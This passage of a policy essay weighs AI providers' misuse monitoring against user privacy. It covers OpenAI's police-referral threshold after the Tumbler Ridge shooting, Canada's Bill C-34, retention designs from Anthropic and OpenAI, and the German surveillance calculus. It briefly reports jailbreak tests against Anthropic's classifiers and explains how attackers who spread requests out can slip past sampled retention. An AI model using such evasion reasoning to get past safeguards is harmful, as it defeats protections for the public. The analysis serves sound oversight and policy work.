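The company has since lowered that threshold. O'Leary wrote that it still looks for an imminent and credible risk, but can now refer users who do not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

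Work on the new criteria had begun "several months" before the letter of 26 February, and so before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention whether staff reviewed the accounts they had banned under the old criteria. If OpenAI still held the records, a review could have given it a second chance to refer this account.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved anyone. In its lawsuit, British Columbia claims that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether that is true depends on what officers would have found in June 2025 and what they could lawfully have done about it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has told the town that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police.

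A lower threshold also affects people who would never have hurt anyone. Suppose, using invented figures, that staff review 10,000 accounts a year that software has flagged for violence, and five of those users would go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, staff refer 100 accounts to the police, including two of the five. Under a looser rule, they refer 1,000, including four. Staff refer twice as many attackers under the looser rule, but the police must look into 449 other people for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that to stop a mass shooting, especially if the police began with a phone call instead of an armed visit. Lowering the threshold still has a marginal contribution and a marginal burden, just as adding a layer does.

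Hindsight makes the looser rule look better than it should. People are examining this account now because its owner killed eight people. In a fair test, reviewers who didn't know about the killings would see the account mixed with others that OpenAI banned for violent content that month, and would decide which ones to refer.

### The case for more linkage between accounts

The second account supports a different remedy, linking a banned user's accounts. A ban does little if the user can return, and reviewers who read the new account without knowing about the old one may underestimate what they see. A vague threat looks more serious from someone the company has already banned for violence, and linking the two accounts would have given reviewers that context.

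O'Leary promised to strengthen the system for detecting returning users and to give priority to "the highest risk offenders". This priority limits the list of people to look for, but doesn't reduce the number of people the provider has to check. To recognise a banned user, the provider must keep some information about that person and compare new accounts with it. The chemistry teacher's account would be compared when she signed up, and a false match could link her to a stranger's record.

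Linking the shooter's accounts might have achieved little without a lower threshold for referring users to the police. If OpenAI had recognised her in the autumn of 2025 and applied its old criteria, it might just have banned her again. A referral in June would have reached the police whatever accounts she opened later. This is a reason to improve referral decisions before account linkage.

The argument for linking accounts is stronger when a user's first account contains too little to justify a referral and the planning appears only in the second. Nobody outside OpenAI and the litigation can yet tell how well this describes Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI asked the California court to keep the chat logs sealed, but on 3 December 2026 the judge ordered it to release most of them on 8 December. If the second account contains clearer warnings than the first, the failure to link them will look more serious.

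### Canada's response

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa and threatened to change the law unless the company improved its procedures for alerting the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, called the resulting promises "cold comfort" (Osman, 2026, *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*). He argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", particularly when they face no consequences for missing them.

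The federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. It would require a chatbot to interrupt a conversation immediately if the user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. The chatbot would then have to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this "almost certainly a direct response" to the shooting.

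The crisis rule would in effect require every covered provider to check conversations for such intentions, but it can work without storing the text or knowing the user's name. It also reaches the user while she is still typing, months before an investigation might, but it relies on her to make the call.

The bill does not require companies to tell the police. Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reported that the province had asked for this requirement and regretted that the bill left it out. The B.C. government (2026) said it would keep insisting on "clear, enforceable expectations" for identifying and reporting credible threats.

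The best argument for leaving out mandatory reporting comes from people who want chatbots regulated. Taylor Owen, who sits on the government's expert panel on online safety, wrote with Helen Hayes that it would require companies to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections" (Canada's constitutional rights). In their brief for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, they also call reporting a last resort that takes effect only when harm is imminent. They would rather regulate how companies design chatbots and assess their risks.

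The law professor Emily Laidlaw took a position between these. She thought the police should investigate a real threat even if it is not imminent, but that a law requiring reports to police of "any possible suspicion" would be unworkable (Lethbridge Herald, 2026). A legal threshold between the two is hard to write. The government considered a reporting duty in 2021 and dropped it after heavy criticism.

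Parliament may still change the bill. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that a House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings, starting in mid-November. By 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca expected amendments (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026).

### What the published figures measure

Companies and researchers have published some figures on how well monitoring works, but few of them measure how much each layer adds to the others. The test of activation monitoring by Alfano and colleagues comes fairly close. The classifier caught 93.1% of harmful excerpts and the language model that read the text caught 72.7%, so between 20.4% and 27.3% of all harmful excerpts set off only the classifier. The text reader could add at most 6.9 percentage points to the classifier's catch rate. A provider deciding whether to run both would want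 to know the exact overlap.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives a clearer comparison of results with and without a layer. The company tested a model with 10,000 prompts designed to extract prohibited information, mostly about dangerous weapons. When the model's own training was the only safeguard, 86% of the prompts succeeded, compared with 4.4% when classifiers also screened the prompts and answers. Adding the classifiers therefore cut successful attempts by about 95%. The prompts were artificial, however, so the result does not show how many real attempts the classifiers stop in a month.

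Anthropic also measured the effect on ordinary users. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports that a later version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. That rate would still mean 5,000 refusals in every 10 million requests.

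These rates should not be applied to a whole monitoring stack. Far more people have an innocent reason to ask about network security or fraud than about the details of a chemical weapon, so a classifier for those broader subjects will probably refuse more lawful requests. Refusal rates also leave out conversations that a classifier flags without blocking, so they don't measure how many innocent conversations are stored for longer.

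The evidence for account-level analysis comes mainly from individual cases. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations. Individual requests could pass for routine technical work, and their purpose became clear only when investigators looked at them together. The case is good evidence that some serious misuse is spread across many interactions, but weaker evidence that account-level analysis prevents harm, because a few of the intrusions had succeeded before Anthropic closed the accounts.

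An OpenAI case from February 2026 shows how refusals and stored records contribute in different ways. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user associated with Chinese law enforcement who wanted help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations, and from these OpenAI inferred a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. The refusal withheld help without requiring storage, and the record of the user's requests revealed the wider operation, though neither necessarily stopped it.

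Tumbler Ridge is an imperfect example of the scattered misuse that OpenAI described in April, because the company's systems flagged the user on her first account and the failure came later, in the decision. To find out which situation is more common, a provider could count how many of its confirmed cases a reader could have recognised from one conversation, how many only from the whole account, and how many only from several accounts.

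Companies choose which cases go into their threat reports, and they have little reason to include cases where a layer added nothing. OpenAI's April statement gives no counts or error rates for any step between a flag and a police referral. To weigh the benefit, an assessor would need at least the number of confirmed cases for each layer, the overlap between layers, the number of police referrals, and what the police found.

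Even a public authority can struggle to get such information. In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and practices and about the shooter's interactions with its products. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), the company did not comply, so the commissioner opened an investigation in June and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI then asked a court to review the order.

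Bill C-34 would help somewhat. Companies would have to publish safety plans that include statistics on flags and moderation, an assessment of how well their measures work and, as BLG (2026) notes, their processes for notifying the police. Accredited researchers could get access to company data. If that access included the underlying cases, they could calculate a layer's marginal contribution, which can't be worked out from the total number of flags.

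### The ratchet

Providers tend to add monitoring layers without removing old ones. When a user whom a provider has banned kills eight people, everyone can see that something failed, and adding another layer is an obvious response. Nobody outside the company notices when a layer goes three years without catching anything the others would have missed. A layer that prevents attacks may be just as hard to observe from outside, so outsiders cannot easily tell a valuable layer from a useless one.

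Incentives inside a company also favor keeping existing layers. A manager who removes one will get the blame if an attack follows and little credit if none does. The privacy gained is spread over millions of users who may never have known about the layer.

The response to Tumbler Ridge followed this pattern. O'Leary promised looser criteria for police referrals, direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and regular reviews of the thresholds for detecting violence. None of her commitments removed or narrowed a layer. In April OpenAI announced that adult users would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify when the user may need support. Marc Miller, the minister responsible for Bill C-34, cited the shooting when he defended the bill before the committee.

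Monitoring measures are sometimes blocked or withdrawn, though. The government did not give British Columbia the reporting duty it wanted, and Anthropic dropped its storage rule after businesses objected. In both cases somebody noticed the burden and could resist it, which is seldom true of a mild layer that affects ordinary users.

It is still reasonable to learn from a failure. A mass shooting can reveal a real gap, and refusing every new layer would be as careless as accepting every one. But the fact that monitoring missed a case doesn't by itself show that more monitoring is needed. Before adding a layer, a provider can go back through the failure and check whether a different decision at any step might have prevented it with the layers already in place. For Tumbler Ridge, this would have led to a review of the referral threshold before any new data collection.

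If the provider still wants the layer, it can make a testable prediction about what the layer will catch. For example, it might predict that a new check will catch 20 confirmed cases a year that the other layers would miss, and set the check to expire after 12 months unless a replay finds roughly that many. A useless layer would then visibly miss its target. The provider should test older layers the same way.

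This works well for fraud, where a provider may have hundreds of cases to replay, but much less well for rare disasters. If a layer adds nothing in 100 independent and representative cases, it could still help in up to about 3% of such cases, at 95% confidence. A provider could reasonably drop a fraud check on that evidence, but a layer that helped in 3% of mass-killing cases might justify a considerable privacy burden, and the provider will never have 100 of those cases to study. It would have to rely on confirmed threats and staged tests, neither of which closely resembles an actual mass killing, and acknowledge in its written decision that it is keeping the layer as a precaution.

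## Keeping detection while collecting less

The third step of the proportionality test is to check whether a less intrusive measure would work nearly as well. A 2026 dispute over business customers' stored conversations is a good case for applying this step, because within weeks two rival companies each proposed a less intrusive response to the same problem.

### The 30-day rule

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic stored every business prompt and answer for 30 days on its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. The rule applied even to customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that the rule overrode zero data retention (ZDR) agreements customers had already negotiated. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, to log every time a person opened it, and to delete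 it after 30 days in almost all cases.

The rule was meant to catch misuse that is visible only across many requests. Axios reported an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks in one conversation about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later one about remote access or what security tools can detect. A defender might ask either question, but the two together look more like preparation for an attack.

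Both companies therefore wanted to examine multiple requests together, but they disagreed about who had to store the text. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called its storage rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", but admitted that customers would dislike it and that it could hurt the business.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. The steps below describe how it works for ZDR customers. They come from OpenAI's announcement and *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective that draws on OpenAI's implementation guide.

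1. A customer's software sends a prompt, and OpenAI's classifiers check the exchange, as they already did under ZDR.
2. If a classifier refers the exchange, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage.
3. The record stays there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where the record is, but no copy.
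4. Automated software examines related exchanges together for signs of misuse.
5. If it finds any, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI learns only the category and severity.
6. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act. The customer can investigate with its own records and can choose to show some to OpenAI, for example to appeal.

If the customer also manages its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key cannot unlock a record by itself.

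The second step saves a lot of storage but could miss some misuse. Suppose an attacker spreads a plan over five harmless-looking requests, no classifier refers any of them, and the sampling rule picks one exchange in ten at random. Software needs at least two of the five to detect a pattern, and the chance that at least two are stored is only about 8%. Sampling works much better against someone who sends 300 versions of the same prompt, since about 30 would be stored. OpenAI's real sampling rule may be more sophisticated than this, but slow, careful attackers will be harder to catch than high-volume ones in any system that stores only part of the traffic.

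The sixth step has a drawback for innocent customers. OpenAI can restrict an account even if no one there has read the text, so a customer that wants to contest a mistaken flag may have to hand over the conversation it was trying to keep private.

ZDR also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material. In its developer documentation, OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers on particular models, with advance written notice. Under Private Retention, it then stores encrypted text on its own infrastructure, and staff read the text only if the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, staff may read flagged text when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. An assessor should therefore list ZDR as a default that OpenAI can change.

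### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

At the start of September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative in which the customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen an employee's login. They send any flags to the customer's own staff for review.

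Controlling the keys protects customers less than it may seem to, because Anthropic's software can still read their text. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* explains that the customer creates the key in its own cloud and Anthropic uses it, while the customer's logs record each use. The software needs this access because nobody has a practical way to scan this many encrypted conversations without decrypting them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same point about both designs, that hiding text from a company's employees is different from hiding it from the company's systems.

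Anthropic writes that no human review by its employees is "required", which is weaker than promising that none will happen. Fully automated review is also one of three options that customers have to switch on. The other two are using their own storage and their own keys. The head of a banking group that helped with the design said its members had worked out "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look". Anthropic's announcement does not list those conditions.

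Sending flags to the customer makes sense when the customer is the victim. If a thief uses a bank's login, the bank's security team wants to know at once and can check whether the employee sent the requests. It makes much less sense when the customer is the attacker, because a front company set up to run cyberattacks would be warned that its activity had been detected. OpenAI at least learns the category and severity of a flag and can close the account. Anthropic doesn't explain what, if anything, it learns about a flag under the new system. Its check on which organisations are eligible should keep out most front companies, but it adds another layer of scrutiny.

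The design also changes who can read an employee's words. Her employer now holds a searchable store of what she typed and receives the alerts about it. The study of shared chatbot accounts suggested that people can be more self-conscious with readers they know than with strangers. A hospital's lawyers may see the design as a clear gain in privacy while a nurse there sees it as a loss.

### What had launched by late November, and what was still unclear

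Convective reported that OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing in phases on 22 September. By late November, OpenAI listed it in its documentation as an available control and cited a technical white paper. Anthropic's progress is less clear. Its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers, but in late November Anthropic still wrote on its help page that it was "introducing" the system.

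In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal applications, though Anthropic can change or withdraw this arrangement. It covers only the storage and review of data, so the real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic. A bank employee who asks about malware can still have her request blocked, and her employer can still lose access.

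Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic gives no length for the rolling window in its design and has never argued that detection needs 30 days. The DeepLearning.AI article, which appeared before OpenAI's white paper, added that neither company had published an independent audit or the exact criteria for a flag. Neither had addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company, which matters because a copyright case has already required OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT chats.

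Some of the missing assurance could come from hardware. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses confidential computing and remote attestation. Confidential computing runs a program inside a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into. Remote attestation gives an outsider cryptographic proof of which program is running there. Together they could show a bank that OpenAI's scanner returns only a category and a severity. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open problems. For example, the proof covers only one version of the program, so someone has to check every update, including urgent ones that a provider will want to install during an attack.

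### Did the provider have to hold the data?

Less than three months after calling data storage essential, Anthropic offered some businesses the same model without it. This is good evidence that storing those customers' data was not strictly necessary. It doesn't show that ZDR detects misuse equally well, because by Anthropic's own argument the temporary arrangement gives up most detection across requests. Anthropic probably made the offer partly because it judged that vetted businesses pose little risk, and partly because a rival's better terms led it to accept more risk.

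Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is a stronger candidate for a milder measure that works as well, since Anthropic's software can still examine traffic over time. It had not been built in June, so an assessor can't fault Anthropic for not using it then. But Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers after many of them found the storage rule hard to accept. If the company had reviewed alternatives before imposing the rule, it might have found this one earlier.

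The companies have not published detection rates for any of these arrangements, so outsiders can't tell how much detection each one loses. A provider could find out by staging the same simulated attacks under each arrangement and counting how many its software finds. It could also replay old cases to see how long it needs to keep text. Suppose it has 100 confirmed cases of misuse, each spread over several requests. Investigators work out how many days of text they needed to recognise the pattern in each case. The figures below are invented.

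| Days of text kept | Cases recognisable | Text held, compared with 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 3% |
| 7 | 82 | 23% |
| 14 | 91 | 47% |
| 30 | 96 | 100% |

Cutting storage from 30 days to seven would reduce the stored text by about 77% but miss 14 cases. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the cases are. If all 14 were spam campaigns, most people would accept the shorter period, but they might not if two were attempts to break into a power station. The replay would also overstate how well the shorter period works, because attackers who knew that text was deleted after a week could spread their requests over two weeks.

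### What consumers have

Neither company offers consumers an equivalent, so the chemistry teacher's question about her antidepressant has weaker protection than a bank's spreadsheet formulas. OpenAI's new system, like ZDR before it, excludes the Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

Anthropic developed its alternative with large businesses, and says its discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Smaller businesses may struggle to benefit because, although Anthropic does not charge for the system, the customer pays for the cloud storage and needs staff to deal with the alerts. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's design, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia argues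 that zero retention moves the work of investigating misuse to the customer rather than removing it.

Providers also have good reason not to copy the business designs directly for individual users, because the user is the person they may suspect. Sending the flag only to her would achieve little, and if she controlled the storage she could delete the evidence. No one between the provider and a private customer can discipline her as a bank can discipline an employee.

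A provider could still copy part of OpenAI's approach. It could encrypt consumer chats so that only its detection software can read them routinely, and let staff open a conversation only after a serious flag and with approval from outside the investigating team. No person would then read most users' chats. The provider could no longer browse old chats for misuse it hadn't thought to look for, and it would need a second key-holder it could trust not to approve every request. These protections would cost money, and consumers have much less power than banks to demand them.

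### Analysing groups before individuals

Aggregate analysis could reduce how often staff read individual chats. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in December 2024. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. The system drops groups with too few users. Analysts see topics such as "help with network configuration" instead of individual chats.

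Clio can find misuse that no single conversation reveals. It helped Anthropic uncover a network of accounts that used similarly structured prompts to produce spam for search engines. It also showed that classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for help with their own résumés and programmers asking about network security. A provider that finds a wrongly flagged group can correct the classifier for everyone in it without reading each person's messages.

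The minimum group size that protects privacy also hides people who act alone. Aggregate analysis would probably have placed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations in a large group about violence, or excluded them because too few others were similar. It can therefore replace some routine searches for spam and fraud networks, but not the detection of a single dangerous user.

Grouping conversations can also put users under suspicion because their conversations resemble other people's. Authorised staff at Anthropic can trace a group back to its accounts for safety work. If the teacher's port-scanning script is placed in a group made up mostly of hackers, she may be investigated because of what strangers typed. A model also still has to read every conversation to summarise it. The privacy gain is largest if the provider keeps only the groups and deletes the individual summaries.

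### Checking only risky capabilities

A provider can also reserve its heavier monitoring layers for the models or subjects where misuse would do the most harm. Anthropic's storage rule partly did this, because it did not cover other models. Its real-time safeguards on Fable 5 are narrower still. Forrester reports that they can block requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions.

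This approach would do most to protect the privacy of the teacher's worksheets and her letter to the landlord, as long as the check for risky subjects deletes what it reads. If the provider stored only the sessions that its safeguards redirected, it could avoid storing at least 95% of all sessions. It would miss misuse outside the listed subjects, such as fraud, and attacks whose individual steps all look like ordinary programming. Those disguised attacks were the reason for the storage rule, so a filter by subject is better for limiting ID checks and human review than for finding patient attackers.

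The rule can also come to cover more models over time. By 9 November, Anthropic had designated six Covered Models, including every version of Fable since June. As ordinary models become more capable, a rule written for exceptional ones may come to cover most business traffic without anyone deciding that it should. The provider can guard against this by defining the threshold by dangerous abilities and by exempting older models when comparable ones are freely available elsewhere.

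### Proving something without giving a name

Identity checks often collect far more information than they need. An age check only has to establish whether someone is an adult, and a programme for security researchers mainly has to establish whether an applicant is a real professional. A privacy-preserving credential lets a person prove one such fact without revealing other personal information.

Suppose a professional body checks a researcher's passport and employment once, then puts a digitally signed credential on her phone. When she asks a chatbot for restricted help, her phone sends a cryptographic proof that she holds a valid credential. The provider learns that the professional body vouches for her, but not her name. A well-designed system also stops the professional body from learning where she used the credential.

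A credential can also help keep banned users from returning. The phone can generate a separate code for each service. The researcher's code for a service stays the same however many accounts she opens there, but nobody can match it with her code on another service. If the provider bans the code, the ban also blocks her new accounts. A passport database can block returning users too, but only by keeping a record of everyone's identity.

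The provider can no longer tell the police whom it has banned, which could matter greatly in a case like Tumbler Ridge. It could ask the issuer to reveal the name under a court order, but only if the designers had built in a way to do so, which would weaken the promise of anonymity. A criminal can also borrow or buy someone else's credential, and people without a suitable document or phone may be shut out. Providers may also be tempted to demand proof more often if checks are cheap and private. The credential also can't hide the researcher's name if she types it into a chat.

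Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can use a simpler version of the idea. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes safety identifiers, which developers attach to requests so that OpenAI can block one misbehaving user instead of the whole organisation. If the identifier is a random code, OpenAI can count repeated misuse without learning who the user is. This doesn't protect the user's identity from the developer, who can still look up the code.

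### Keeping records apart and deleting scores sooner

A provider that does need identity documents can store them separately from chats, as the EU's top court required for internet addresses and names. A curious employee or a thief who gets into one system then finds the documents or the chats, but not both. Detecting misuse across accounts takes longer, because investigators need permission before linking the two. If the provider grants permission automatically, the separation gives little protection, and whoever controls the link between the systems becomes a valuable target.

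Scores are easier to reduce, and the benefit could be large. Anthropic keeps consumers' scores for up to seven years. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for its business API, which can include classifier outputs, for up to 30 days, though it allows itself longer where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. The comparison suggests that seven years needs a specific justification, but it doesn't prove that 30 days is enough for consumers, because they are a different kind of customer.

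Suppose one classifier falsely flags 0.5% of innocent users each month, the same invented rate as before, and its errors are independent. With 30-day storage, about 0.5% of innocent users have a false flag on record at any time. With seven-year storage, the share rises to about 34% among long-standing users. If the errors fall repeatedly on the same people, the share is lower, but each of them has many old flags on record.

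Deleting scores sooner would make it harder to recognise someone who misuses the service once a year. The provider could address this by keeping scores for longer only when a reviewer has confirmed misuse, and deleting them promptly when the reviewer clears the user. Earlier deletion would also make it harder to replay old cases when deciding whether a layer is still worth keeping, but the provider could keep monthly totals and a small set of confirmed cases with the account details removed. Staff might copy an expiring score into a permanent note such as "previously flagged", so the deletion rule has to cover notes and account labels too.

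## Who could carry out a whole-system review

German lawyers have argued since 2010 about who should review surveillance as a whole. Alexander Roßnagel, a law professor, developed the surveillance calculus from that year's ruling by the Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) on stored telephone data.

Under Roßnagel's proposal, the legislature tests the proportionality of a new surveillance measure twice, first on its own and then as part of the total burden of all surveillance. If the measure passes the first test but fails the second, the legislature may adopt it only in place of an existing one. For example, a parliament that makes phone companies store everyone's traffic data could not also order the storage of data on everyone's road journeys, flights and energy use. If the new measure works better than the one it replaces, security can improve while total surveillance stays the same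 or falls.

Gerson (2022), in *Wunsch und Wirklichkeit einer sog. „Überwachungsgesamtrechnung“*, points out that all this rests on one paragraph of the ruling, and that the BVerfG never used the term *Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*. Critics call that paragraph a passing remark about mass data storage that did not affect the outcome. Their objection matters in a dispute over what the constitution requires of parliament, but an AI company does not need a constitutional mandate to test its monitoring twice.

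### The procedure proposed in 2022

Twelve years later there was still no agreed way to do the calculation, so Roßnagel, Bile and colleagues proposed a version that could start at once and improve over time (*Zur Einführung einer Überwachungsgesamtrechnung*, 2022).

1. List the federal laws that permit surveillance, with a short description of each power.
2. Add details as they become available, such as the kind of data, the people covered, the trigger, the time limits and the links between laws.
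3. Record the safeguards, and check whether they work in practice.
4. Sort the laws into perhaps three classes of intensity, if the classes are simple enough for readers to follow, so that people know which laws to examine first.
5. Later, add how often agencies use each power and whether it deters people from exercising their rights.

A provider could also start with the list and leave the score for later, because even an incomplete list is useful, whereas a score is hard to calculate until most of the data are in. Roßnagel and his colleagues would also record how each law came about, including whether a ministry introduced it in a committee's last session before the final vote. For a monitoring layer, the equivalent would be to record who proposed it and whether anyone outside the safety team saw it before launch.

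Roßnagel and colleagues want parliament and the public, rather than the compilers of the list, to decide whether the total is too high. They think a fixed ceiling is neither possible nor sensible. They also warn that the compilers could hide legal judgements behind figures that look objective, or treat the present level of surveillance as normal and so help to legitimise it.

The paper proposes giving the work to a permanent, independent scientific body. If ministries or parliament carried out the review, the governing parties could shape the result to suit their plans. The body's supervisory board could include members of parliament, academics and civil society groups, though the paper acknowledges that this might let party politics influence the body.

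The first version would leave out surveillance by private companies unless a law requires it or gives the state access to the data, so it would miss most of what an AI provider does on its own initiative. Gerson also favours leaving out private data. He argues that nobody can map surveillance without error, capture all of it or literally calculate it, and that only a modest, practical version is achievable.

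In 2016 the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works published a handbook covering every Austrian law that contained surveillance powers, the technology available to the authorities and how the measures interact. Roßnagel and his colleagues think the handbook is better for informing citizens than for guiding legislators, and note that such a task never really ends. But it shows that outsiders can compile such a list without permission. They could do the same for an AI company using its public documents.

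### The freedom commission

Listing existing laws does not prevent new ones, so some German politicians also wanted a body to examine new laws. The liberal FDP proposed a "freedom commission" in May 2020 to check Covid restrictions, but its motion failed. The party also campaigned for the surveillance calculus, and a parliamentary committee held a hearing on it in February 2021. The party called for a calculus "instead of further restrictions of civil rights" in the title of its motion, which is recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 121. Sitzung* (2021).

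After the election that autumn, the FDP formed a government with the Social Democrats and the Greens. Their coalition agreement promised a scientific evaluation of existing security laws, a surveillance calculus and a freedom commission that would advise on new security bills. It did not settle what the calculus would include or where the commission would sit.

*Grundrechtsschonende Sicherheit* (Ahmed, Kroll and Stephanblome, 2022) explains how such a commission could have some effect. The commission would see bills while ministries were still drafting them, whereas parliament's oversight committee mostly examines how security laws work once they are in force. Some members of parliament feared that experts would take over their job. The reply is that parliament would still make the decision, and a standing commission would add a continuing exchange to its hearings, which collect selected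 opinions on one occasion.

Britain and Australia each have a single official who reviews terrorism or national security laws. The government chooses that person and is not obliged to respond to the reports. Ahmed and colleagues prefer a commission like the German Ethics Council, which has 26 members. Parliament proposes half of the members and the government proposes the other half, but no member may belong to parliament or the government. Ahmed and colleagues would also require the legislature to respond to the commission's recommendations and give reasons for departing from them.

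A company could, at almost no cost, require its board to explain in writing any decision to keep a monitoring layer that the reviewers wanted to remove. The board would still be free to keep the layer, but the requirement would put some pressure on a board that ignored good advice, at least if outsiders could read the explanation.

### What became of the German project

Politicians criticized the calculus before anyone had done any calculations. In September 2023, interior ministers from the Christian Democratic parties, then in opposition nationally, complained that a year had passed without a new data retention law. In a statement published by the Hessisches Innenministerium (2023), the interior ministry of Hesse, they listed work on the "so-called" calculus among the few things the government had done instead, and said that serious crimes such as child abuse were continuing every day.

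The research began only in January 2024. Two federal ministries had given the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law about a year for the work, according to the institute's *Security Laws on the Test Bench* (2024). The state interior ministers then rejected the project regardless of what it might find, the news site netzpolitik.org reported under the heading *Sicherheitsgesamtrechnung*. The ministers are responsible for the state police forces, whose records the researchers needed.

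The freedom commission also made little progress. In June 2024 the civil society alliance Bündnis F5 was still lobbying for a law to establish it, according to an entry in the lobbying register (Bundestag's *Freiheitskommission & Überwachungsgesamtrechnung* (2024)). The coalition collapsed that November.

The institute delivered its results in January 2025. According to heise online, the justice minister wanted to publish them before the general election, but the interior ministry was in no hurry. The results appeared online on a Friday in May, without comment from either ministry. The new coalition agreement between the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats did not mention continuing the project, and those parties had firmly rejected the idea when they last governed together.

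The institute continues the project as the Surveillance Barometer and, according to the Max Planck Society, plans to update its online catalogue of powers every year. But legislators don't have to consult it. In December 2025 the Gesellschaft für Informatik (2025), the German association of computer scientists, objected to draft federal laws on automated data analysis and on matching biometric data against the internet, the kind of drafts a freedom commission was meant to examine.

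The project produced a method and a catalogue, but it depended on ministries and agencies that could withhold data, delay publication and ignore the findings. A company's review would have the same weakness unless a decision depended on it, for example under a rule that no new monitoring layer can run for more than a few months without a review.

### A British proposal for connected systems

In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) reached a similar idea by studying how UK police and intelligence agencies should judge automated analysis of data they have already collected. The work came from CETaS, the security centre of the Alan Turing Institute, and drew on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, mainly officials and lawyers.

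The agencies assessed proportionality case by case. One interviewee thought it might be possible to score each technique for intrusiveness, but warned that "cocktails of techniques" have a greater effect than the same techniques used separately. Janjeva and colleagues recommended that agencies set up processes to monitor the cumulative intrusion caused over a long period by automated systems that feed into each other. An agency could start by counting its automated systems and comparing the number with earlier years, measuring how fast its data processing is growing, and mapping how the systems feed each other inside and outside the organisation.

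The map would be the most useful of these for an AI provider. Some of the framework's questions would also transfer easily to a monitoring stack: whether a result could lead to the collection of more data, whether one system passes its result to another before a person has looked at it, and whether the intrusion stays constant, adds up or multiplies as the system covers more people.

The researchers also recommend that when a system needs more data now so that agencies can collect less later, the agencies measure whether the reduction happens. A provider that stores chats to train a better classifier, and promises to store fewer once it works, should likewise state how large the reduction will be and when it will happen.

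CETaS was writing for public bodies that already have outside supervision. They need an independent body's approval to use many of their most intrusive powers, so an internal map of systems would supplement an existing check. In an AI company, the same map might be the only check, and the company's own employees would draw it.

### European law

Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already requires companies to assess some of their monitoring. A company must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. It must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and safeguards. Software that reads millions of people's health questions would very probably require an assessment. EU regulators' guidelines also list combining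 datasets as one of nine signs of high risk.

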